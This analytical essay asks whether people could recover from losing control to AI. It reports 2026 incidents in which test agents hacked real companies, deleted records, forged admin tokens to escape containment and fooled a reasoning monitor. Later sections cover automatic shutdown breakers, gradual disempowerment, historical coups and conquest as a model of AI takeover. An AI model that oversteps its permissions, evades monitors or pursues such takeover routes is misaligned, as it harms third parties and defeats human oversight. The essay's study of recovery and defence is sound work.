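The models' access ended in different ways. Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same test, it usually kept attacking. Opus 4.7 also identified its target as a real company but continued. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so ending the test did not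 undo the harm.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials found in public code repositories in the other two, then stopped after identifying the companies as real. Irregular says it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. In Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google says that the companies suffered no damage and that it does not consider the behaviour misaligned. Google's judgement deserves some caution, because Anthropic was similarly reassuring about its own incidents in July and later changed its mind. A closer study had found that Anthropic's models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

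Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another organisation and exploited a flaw in an outside service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, then wrote to Meta's chief executive to question how well the company could contain its models and detect unusual behaviour as it happened. Her letter responded to what Meta had chosen to publish. RAND's players had expected this kind of dependence, noting that the government would need the owners of affected networks to tell it what an AI was doing.

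Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made the quickest discovery, on its own computers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July. Agents had been acting without permission against real people and organisations since 25 July. The institute found 19 such instances across 122 test attempts (quoted in Willison, 2026). None of the 19 succeeded, and none is known to have caused harm. Out-Law reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them what was off limits. The institute declared an incident and ended the tests.

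### The warnings OpenAI missed

The break-in at Hugging Face came closest to a contest with an adversary. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board again, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. By 4 July, agents had administrator access to Artifactory and were using it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

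From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it. Its staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose AI had attacked the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. On their own computers, the staff instead ran a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

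OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, a day after another alert. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies then compared their evidence. Making the link took nine days from the start of the break-in, slightly longer than the week in RAND's script. Conditions were favourable, because OpenAI had the agents' files and was willing to share what it found. A government might take far longer if it were investigating a foreign developer or an AI that had deleted its records.

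OpenAI then took several more days to shut everything down. It blocked the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they had to stop one more version they had missed. OpenAI ran all of these systems itself and needed nobody's permission to switch anything off.

The agents had also left a digital signing key on OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the key and used it to regain administrator access, though the earlier agents may not have left it there for that purpose. Leftovers like this are one reason for Gruetzemacher's advice to finish neutralising a threat before restoring services.

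| Incident | When it began | When someone recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About seven months |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Google | May | By late July | Two to three months |
| OpenAI | 8 July, when agents got back online | 20 July | 12 days |
| AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |

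### Why an AI that resists would be harder to stop

Developers could end these incidents because the models were running on computers they controlled, and because the models did not try to stop them. Anthropic found no sign that its models had hidden evidence, coordinated with other agents or pursued goals beyond the test. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and they forged credentials to get past its controls, but their goal was to get the answers to a test. OpenAI (2026) describes them as "hyperfocused" on that narrow goal. Agents with a goal of surviving would have had reason to copy themselves elsewhere before anyone reacted, and might also have tried to disable security monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

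These cases are therefore weak evidence that people could recover from a deliberate attack. They are stronger evidence that detection could be slow. If people can overlook a model for seven months when it isn't trying to hide, they could take even longer to notice one that is.

Detection has probably improved since then. The developers had switched off many usual safeguards for these tests, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch and block this kind of behaviour. But another of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had concluded in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

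Delay would do much more damage if an AI were copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every week, there would be about a third more after three days, more than three times as many after 12 days, and 8,192 times as many after 13 weeks, which is roughly the delay for the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents.

### Plans, and the power to use them

RAND's players wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis, and thought the United States had not done the work needed to write one. Several research organisations have started this work. Gruetzemacher lists two plans from RAND, one on how different organisations would prepare together for an emergency and one on the institutions governments would need first. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed judging the danger by whether an AI is misaligned, whether it accepts correction and how much power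 it has. It has also examined the gaps in the British government's arrangements.

Gruetzemacher considers the plan by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, more specific than the others. It focuses on limits people can set before anything goes wrong, namely where they use an AI, which tools it can reach and what permissions it has. A careful check of these limits might have found the open internet connections in the Irregular tests. But these plans are only advice, and an official who had read them all might still lack the authority to act.

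Existing laws give governments some power to act, but few were written with a rogue AI in mind. Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. It is unclear how far this power extends to the modern internet, or whether an AI with no country behind it would count as a threat of war. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but does not let the state switch off a model. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but this would not necessarily stop a developer from running it privately.

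Rules about which models companies may sell might have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Government evaluators working inside the company would have had a better chance of seeing the warnings in May and June, but they would also have needed the authority to stop the tests.

### Shutting down without waiting for a decision

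Officials might be too slow even with clear authority, because some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests installing automatic circuit breakers at three levels. A company could have software that cuts off any AI that exceeds set limits. A country could prepare to divide its networks and order emergency shutdowns across whole industries. Governments could agree in advance on how to disconnect systems in several countries at once. If a breaker failed or came under attack, it should disconnect the system by default.

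Gruetzemacher thinks people could build many of these now at low political cost, since power grids already disconnect automatically when their frequency goes wrong. The best case for them is at the level of a single site, where a mistake does limited harm. Suppose each breaker has a one in 10,000 chance of going off by mistake on any given day. A thousand data centres with one breaker each would have about 36 unnecessary shutdowns a year between them, which would be annoying but tolerable. A single breaker for a country's whole power supply would have a

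$$1 - 0.9999^{365} \approx 3.6\%$$

chance each year of causing a national blackout for no reason. Gruetzemacher accepts that automatic breakers are generally a poor fit for shutdowns on that scale. The possible exceptions have extreme thresholds, for cases in which people have already lost the ability to respond. Operators might also need standing orders to shut down infrastructure if they could no longer reach the officials in charge.

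Manual backups would make all of these measures easier to use. Players in every run of the RAND exercise wanted to be able to switch essential services such as finance, food and health care to backup systems that the AI had not touched. If a hospital can run on paper records for a week, officials can cut its network connection for that long. Hugging Face similarly recommends that defenders choose and test in advance an AI model they can run themselves.

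### Can preparation make an impossible recovery possible?

Gruetzemacher claims that preparation could turn some impossible recoveries into extremely costly ones. People could design important systems around physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get round, so they would not need to outsmart a superintelligence. For example, software cannot close a circuit breaker if someone has locked its handle open and the AI has no robot nearby. The argument draws on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, which aims to remove the reliable ways of attacking a system, so that an AI must rely on methods that often fail or get noticed, such as persuading a guard.

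This is more plausible than it may sound, because defenders only need to protect the few things that all of an AI's plans require, rather than anticipate every plan. But people often build such protections incorrectly. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents sent Artifactory a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and a software flaw caused Artifactory to return a validly signed token. The agent got in without breaking any cryptography. A superintelligence would presumably find many more such mistakes, including some in the physical switches and the procedures around them.

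Persuasion could also work much better for a superintelligence than for a human spy. A lock that needs a human's approval depends on that person's judgement, and an AI could approach thousands of people with access until one agreed to help. Requiring several people at separate sites to approve each important action would make this harder, but it would also slow ordinary work and create constant pressure to relax the rule.

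If hardening works, it might change when an AI acts. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI that has no easy route to power and expects people to replace it soon might take large risks. Hardening could therefore lead to a failed attempt that gives people an early warning, or it could provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

Shutdown switches are themselves dangerous because whoever controls them can use them for other purposes. Players in two of RAND's exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting switches in large numbers of networked products. A government that could disconnect every robot and data centre in an emergency could also disconnect those belonging to an opposition party. A rogue AI might use the same controls to disable defensive systems that people were relying on. Breakers that disconnect by default are especially vulnerable,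 since an attacker can cause a shutdown just by damaging one. An AI might also exploit standing orders by cutting the telephone lines to trick operators into blacking out their own country.

Switches that staff can operate only by hand, on site, would be much harder to misuse from a distance. They would also be slower, and would depend on each site still having people who knew how to use them and were willing to.

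## Can a gradual loss of control be reversed?

Emergency switches are useful only if someone recognises an emergency. When disempowerment is gradual, nobody may ever have a reason to use one, because each step looks like an ordinary decision to save money or get better advice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the best-known account of how such steps could add up to a permanent loss of control.

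Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, which gives governments and companies a direct reason to please them. Institutions also need people's work and attention, since a government can't do much without taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

AI could weaken human control in several areas at once, even if no AI sought power. In the economy, people would lose their jobs and then their say in what companies do. In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and might exploit their weaknesses. In politics, the state would become an efficient bureaucracy that AI runs and citizens can't influence, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the argument.

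In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the argument in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, but he praises its point about culture. Until now, a society whose beliefs stopped people from working or staying alive would have collapsed. If AI did the work, such beliefs could keep spreading.

### A state that stops needing its taxpayers

Suppose a government gets most of its revenue by taxing wages and spending, and these taxes take 30% of what people earn. If each dollar it spends on schools adds five dollars to pupils' lifetime earnings, it gets back $1.50. AI then takes over much of the work that graduates used to do, and the gain falls to two dollars, so the government gets back only 60 cents. It now has no financial incentive to educate people, even though their work is still far from worthless and schooling still earns pupils twice what it costs.

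Meanwhile, automated companies now pay most of the country's taxes. A teachers' strike over school cuts hardly reduces revenue, so ministers listen more to a company that threatens to move its data centres abroad. The companies also pay for election campaigns, and AI-written news makes further automation seem natural. Some voters still want to tax the companies more, but the finance ministry has replaced most of its economists with AI, so few officials can check the AI's forecast that the tax would ruin the country. People's economic losses have made their political losses harder to correct, and cultural changes have made both harder to notice.

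*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such a government to one that lives on oil. It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. A government with plenty of oil needs people's money less. The *intelligence curse* is the same problem with AI as the source of income.

Oil wealth doesn't always lead rulers to neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, just over $8,000 from 1995 to 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think the difference depends on how rulers judge the threats to their power.

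AI is more worrying than oil because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do the work of the ministries and the army, which would make a ruler less afraid of the public as well as less dependent on their taxes.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should pass laws to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's good record on child deaths. An AI tax wouldn't give people back their leverage over the government, because the government would depend even more on AI for its income and people would depend on the government's willingness to share it.

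### Why nobody wants to withdraw first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a society could reach "irreversible entanglement" with AI, where people can no longer take back control. In this scenario, companies start by using AI to write emails, then let it run departments and supply chains. The work becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow, so they need more AI to manage it. Eventually, people no longer have the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods.

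Competition keeps the process going. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and an army without AI would lose to an army with it. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One keeps automating and grows 10% a year, while the other takes decisions back from AI and grows 3% a year. After ten years, the ratio of the second economy to the first is

$$\left(\frac{1.03}{1.10}\right)^{10} \approx 0.52.$$

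The country that withdrew is richer than when it started, but its economy is only about half the size of its rival's, and it may struggle to defend itself. If both had withdrawn, they would still be equal. Each country therefore has reason to wait for the other to withdraw first.

An agreement could solve this if countries could check that others were keeping it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause in AI development would last, because militaries want the most dangerous abilities and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into military command. So people who fear dependence on military AI may still see no safe way to do without it.

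The pressure to keep relying on AI is weaker in institutions that have no foreign rivals. A country that returned its primary schools or family courts to people would pay more to run them, but it wouldn't lose a war. It could start there and leave the army and exporters until other countries were ready to move too.

Entanglement may also be less final than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. But governments still regulate electricity prices, replace the companies that run the grid and close power stations one at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. As long as people can make those changes, they can depend heavily on AI without losing control of it.

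### Could ownership and votes be enough?

Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues haven't shown that people would lose their economic power. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and other assets, and AIs could invest the income for them. Competition doesn't require owners to give up their property, since they can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. Even if AIs earned wages, competition among them might push those wages down to the AIs' running costs, and governments could tax anything above that.

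This is a good answer to the claim that *everyone* would lose power. In the imagined country, shareholders in the automated companies are richer than ever. But most people own very little, so they would have lost both their wages and their influence. Davidson agrees that the danger is real for them. He guesses that if people solve technical AI alignment, a future in which all humans lose power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If a few people kept control, they could still order a reversal, but everyone else would have to persuade or defeat them.

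Owners would also need a state that enforced their rights. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments might have nothing to fall back on. Formal rights can also outlast real power. Britain collects its taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. However, British kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Parliament fought and executed one king and later replaced another.

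*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of legal entity for AI agents called an A-corp, relies on politics instead. In its proposal, people would keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and could tax the A-corps' assets to support those who had lost their jobs. Norway offers some support for this view. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and its people share in the wealth. But only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, so the government still needs taxpayers. Nobody has tested whether voters would keep their influence over a government that hardly needed their taxes.

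Whether people can reverse a loss of control also depends on how strong their institutions were beforehand. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' framework depends on institutions already serving people well enough for corrections to work. Where politicians already ignore voters, voters would have less influence to lose to AI, but they would also have weaker tools for regaining it.

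### Would honest AI advisers help?

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires powerful people to let a disaster happen. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would do that if truthful, superintelligent assistants were warning them about it. These leaders would meet repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke an agreement, which makes cooperation easier. Millions of AIs could also work on improving alignment. Davidson thinks the AIs would probably either make steady progress or be too misaligned to make much. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, that would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment. If they just weren't trying to help, he thinks people would probably notice, though he accepts that moderate misalignment might persist.

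In his own attempt at a stronger version of the argument, he gives one reason people might not get honest advice. Companies might make more money from AIs that flatter people than from AIs that tell them unwelcome truths. Customers might then adopt beliefs that justified their choices, such as that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. The few who still wanted honest AIs would have trouble persuading the rest, who would take their warnings as insults.

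Honest advice could fail even if everyone listened to it. In the imagined country, a parent's AI might truthfully say that cutting schools would leave the next generation unable to run anything, while the treasury's AI truthfully says that schools lose money. The AIs agree on the facts, but the parent and the treasury want different things, and the treasury has the power. Aligned AI would help most where people already shared an interest and lacked only information or a trustworthy way to make a deal.

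It also matters whom a government's AI obeys. An AI that served the president personally could help turn a republic into a dictatorship, and one that served a ministry might protect that ministry's budget and powers against the voters it is meant to serve.

### Does slow change leave enough time?

Davidson argues that people could respond to gradual problems as they appeared, because by then they would understand the problems much better and have powerful AI to help. He therefore thinks researchers can leave most work on these problems for later.

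Jedlička also expects a response, arguing that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as protest, political conflict and people's dislike of being controlled. Hollywood's writers, for example, demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Countries would also change at different speeds. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has more control over how companies use AI. A country that changed slowly could keep skills and institutions that others had lost.

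This is a convincing case against a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness, but it doesn't show that the people resisting would win. Jedlička accepts that machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. AI would also create supporters, including workers at AI companies and everyone else whose living depended on those companies, and Jedlička imagines these "AI-loyalists" becoming a powerful political bloc. Strikes have a limit too, because a writers' strike works only while studios need writers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. During that period, the remaining workers could still strike.

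Sahoo is more pessimistic about ordinary safeguards. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions that let people challenge AI decisions and must attend to high-impact problems still lose human capacity until they reach the reversibility threshold, but this takes 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. This evidence is weak because it comes from a simulation, not from records of real institutions.

Sahoo proposes making government deliberately inefficient. Constitutions would protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term risks, and humans would have to deliberate over certain important decisions even if AI could make them faster. Sahoo would also restrict corporate political speech to stop companies from turning economic power into political power. In the imagined country, such rules would have kept some economists in the finance ministry. The rules would be easiest to pass early, while the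 government still needed its voters. The main objection to waiting is that people would understand the problem better but be less able to do anything about it.

### Do people lose the skills they hand to AI?

If voters did decide to take work back from AI, someone would have to know how to do it. The most direct evidence that AI can erode experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. One type, called an adenoma, can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen.

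Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger than the observed 6 points.

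According to The Hospitalist, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies would use AI after it arrived, so the doctors couldn't have caused the drop by saving AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But the comparison with the earlier months wasn't randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the season or the mix of patients could have changed. The drop was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues found this surprising, but it could partly be chance, since a centre with an unusually good three months will often do worse in the next three.

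The review found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings a reassuring signal that doctors may learn from AI over time. It is also uncertain how much hospitals would lose by giving up the AI. Randomised trials suggested AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that later studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

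Even if the Polish result is right, it doesn't show that the loss was permanent. The centres kept using AI, so the study couldn't measure how quickly doctors would have recovered without it. Experienced doctors who had become less attentive might need only a few weeks of practice to recover.

A profession that stopped training people would have a harder time recovering. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies that replace junior staff with AI save money now but lose their future experts, while the AI's output hides the decline. Drago and Laine expect companies to hire fewer beginners first and dismiss senior staff much later. Suppose careers last 40 years and a profession's members are spread evenly across them. If it stopped hiring, three-quarters of its members would still be working after ten years and half after 20. The profession would look healthy for a long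 time, and its members could still train newcomers if they had kept practising, but the last of them would retire after 40 years.

### Taking work back from AI

Some organisations have already returned work to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It apologised to the staff and let them stay.

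These reversals were easy because the AI had done worse than the companies hoped and plenty of people still knew how to answer customers' questions. Competition was also pushing the companies to give the work back to people. In gradual disempowerment, competition would push companies to keep using AI, because it would be better and cheaper than people.

The US Navy offers a closer comparison, although it doesn't involve AI. In 2015, the Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, about a decade after dropping it, because an enemy might disable the far more accurate satellite navigation. The Navy was willing to maintain an inferior method as a backup, much as Sahoo wants governments to do. But it only had to restore a course, and many sailors outside the Navy had kept using the method. Restoring a whole ministry's ability to work without AI would be much harder.

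### How to tell whether dependence is reversible

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies' share of revenue rose towards the shares that oil and mining provide in resource-rich states, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold. But this measure alone can't show whether people could reverse the change. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norwegians can vote out a government that wastes the money, while most Congolese people have seen little benefit from their country's minerals.

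Institutions could measure how much they depend on AI by switching it off for a short time. Suppose a hospital can manage for three days without its AI scheduling system, but its staff need ten days to learn to do the work themselves. Switching the system off everywhere at once would harm patients, but the hospital might still be able to replace it one ward at a time. If the hospital repeated the exercise every year and the learning time rose from 10 days to 14 and then 20, it would know that its dependence was growing, even if the system had never failed. It could also count the staff who can still train others, because once none were left, it would have to find teachers elsewhere to recover.

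Tests of political control would need to look at outcomes, not just at how often people follow AI advice, because deferring to AI is not necessarily a problem, as *Who's in Charge?* points out. A better test would find cases in which voters or their representatives wanted something different from what an AI recommended, and see who got their way. For example, a city council could change the goals of its AI planning system and record whether the decisions changed, how long it took and who could block the change. Researchers would have to do this for different groups, since an average could hide a small elite that always got its way. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people would have to make a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter most.

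The loss a country would suffer by withdrawing from AI on its own may be the hardest thing to measure. Economists could estimate this loss for each industry, and how many other countries would have to join before it became bearable. A country's dependence on AI in its courts would be fairly easy to reverse if it could return to human judges without other countries' help. But if every major power had to disarm its military AI on the same day, people might never manage to do it, even with all the necessary skills and legal rights.

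## What does history show about regaining lost power?

Nobody has yet had to take a country back from an AI, so the only evidence on regaining lost power comes from struggles among humans. Some people lost power within hours to their own generals or foreign invaders, while others lost it over years, as elected leaders took over the courts and the news media or as servants became too powerful to dismiss.

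### The first week of a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

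In many of the 230 failed coup attempts, the government stopped the plotters quickly and probably never lost power, so these were probably not recoveries. A few were real reversals. In August 1991, Soviet plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. If he had returned on the eighth day, the same coup would count as a success. Powell and Thyne concede that their seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Because they don't follow events past it, their figures don't measure how often people won power back later.

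Some coup plotters gave power back themselves. The leaders of Mauritania's 2005 coup held elections and banned members of the military from running. The country had another coup in 2008.

A coup often depends on soldiers who were not part of the plot. In 1962, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed to seize power because he couldn't win support throughout the military. A government that has lost the palace can still win while soldiers are choosing sides. An AI that controlled its own machines would not have to wait for soldiers to choose a side. People might also spend the first week working out who had attacked them, as Hugging Face did.

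### How insurgencies end

People who miss that early chance have to fight from a weaker position, often for years. RAND's *How Insurgencies End*, Ben Connable and Martin Libicki's study of 89 modern cases, found that insurgencies last about ten years and that governments win more often in the long run. RAND's summary of the study, *How Insurgencies End; Key Indicators, Tipping Points, and Strategy* (2010), explains that governments are typically stronger, better organised and more professional than the groups fighting them.

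Insurgents need outside support to survive, and losing a foreign state's support cripples them. They also need sanctuary, a place the government can't easily reach. Governments do better without outside support, but those that lose it mid-campaign tend to lose the war. A government that relied on a company's AI to fight a rogue AI would run a similar risk, because the company's AI might stop working or change sides during the fight.

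Connable and Libicki also looked for signs that a war was about to turn. Useful signs include how many insurgents desert or defect, how often the government infiltrates them, and how willing civilians are to report on them. An AI that could listen through people's phones would depend much less on these reports.

These results apply only loosely to a fight against AI. Many insurgents want power they never had, so not all of their defeats are failures to regain lost power. The average insurgency also lasts ten years, which is a very long time to fight an opponent that can grow. If the number of an AI's robots doubled every year, it would have about 1,000 times as many after ten years.

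### The Inca state that outlived its empire

The Incas of Peru had a refuge for about 35 years but never regained power. According to *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (Cartwright, 2022), they governed about 10 million people before European diseases, which spread faster than the Europeans did, killed between 65% and 90% of that population. The dead included the emperor, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the throne. In November 1532, the Spanish adventurer Francisco Pizarro captured the winner, Atahualpa, in a surprise attack that killed 7,000 Incas and no Spaniards. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom and executed him anyway. Peoples who resented Inca rule gave the Spanish food and soldiers, and a year after the capture the Spanish took Cuzco, the capital.

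Pizarro then governed through a young Inca prince, Manco. Manco was partially disempowered, since he kept his title, his court and an army, which he at first lent to the Spanish to fight Atahualpa's remaining forces. When he later tried to leave Cuzco, the Spanish imprisoned him. After his release, he told them he was going on a religious pilgrimage and would bring back a golden statue. He left on 18 April 1536 and started a war.

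The siege of Cuzco began on 6 May. Manco had perhaps 100,000 warriors, while the Spanish had 196 soldiers and about 2,000 native allies. The Incas seized the fortress above the city, set fire to the city's thatched roofs with heated stones and dug pits to stop the Spanish horses. Elsewhere, they trapped two relief columns in ravines and wiped them out. But local people smuggled food to the Spanish at night, and the Spanish retook the fortress. Most of Manco's soldiers were farmers, and by August they had to go home for the harvest or let their communities starve.

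The Incas came close to besieging Cuzco again. In January 1537, Manco beat off an attack on his base, partly by diverting a river to flood the ground where the Spanish cavalry would have fought. By March, however, the Spanish had received hundreds of reinforcements, and another 400 men were returning from Chile. Manco withdrew. The uprising had killed more than 700 Spaniards in the surrounding country and on the roads, but no more than 20 in Cuzco. Critics later argued that Manco should have attacked the city before his whole army had gathered.

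Manco retreated to Vilcabamba, a region of mountains and forest, and destroyed the bridge behind him. The chapter *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire* describes how he and three of his sons kept a small state going there until 1572. Manco's raids were so frequent that the Spanish had to found a new town on the road between Cuzco and Lima. The Spanish invaded Vilcabamba twice by 1539, but he escaped into the forest both times.

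The Spanish were also fighting one another. Supporters of a rival murdered Pizarro in 1541, and his brother Gonzalo later led a rebellion against the king of Spain and killed the viceroy. Manco had hoped for such divisions, but they did him little good. He gave refuge to a few Spaniards from a losing faction, and around 1544 they stabbed him to death, hoping to win favour with the Spanish authorities.

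His sons negotiated as well as fought. One left Vilcabamba in 1557 in return for a rich estate. Another, Titu Cusi, accepted Spanish rule in a treaty in 1566 but stayed in the mountains. After he died suddenly, his followers killed a Spanish envoy, which gave the viceroy a reason to invade. Several hundred Spaniards attacked with Andean allies. Some of the soldiers were sons of Spanish men and Inca noblewomen, and were fighting their own cousins. An informant told the Spanish where the Incas planned to ambush them. The Incas burned their town and fled, probably hoping that the invaders would soon run out of supplies, as the Spanish had in 1539. But the invaders stayed for two months, hunted down the leaders and beheaded the last ruler, Tupac Amaru, in Cuzco.

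Martínez (2020) notes in *La rebelion de Manco Inka* that the Spanish had more or less contained the Inca state by the time Manco was murdered. If so, the Incas lost their last chance to retake the empire at least 28 years before they lost their last chance to keep a small independent state. The Spanish could replace their losses from overseas, while the Incas had no foreign ally and had lost most of their people and farmland. A small group of humans resisting AI might likewise still be fighting decades after its last real chance to win.

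### Conquest as a precedent for AI takeover

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that an AI might not need overwhelming power to take over the world. Pizarro, who conquered Peru, reached Inca territory with 168 soldiers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500, and two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized enough ports by 1513 to give Portugal control of Indian Ocean trade.

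Kokotajlo thinks these men won because their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', though not by a huge margin. They knew little about the places they invaded and kept fighting among themselves. An AI with a similar advantage might start by advising one group of people against another. By the time its side won, it might be the real ruler, using the people who obeyed it to put down those who didn't.

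Readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had made much progress before smallpox arrived, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He still limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped that qualification after reading three long history books.

The population figures alone support Kokotajlo. If disease had killed 90% of 10 million people, a million would have been left, or about 6,000 for each of Pizarro's soldiers. But disease also killed the emperor and left his sons fighting over the succession, which would have weakened the Incas far more than the loss of population did. So Kokotajlo's limit seems worth keeping, at least for Peru. His argument still has some force, because an AI could wait for a human war or help to start one.

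Kokotajlo may also understate the conquistadors' technological advantage. A battle that killed 7,000 people on the other side and no Spaniards suggests a large advantage, and Cartwright describes the Spanish cavalry as nearly invincible. Kokotajlo also says the conquistadors had few failures, but some were severe. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

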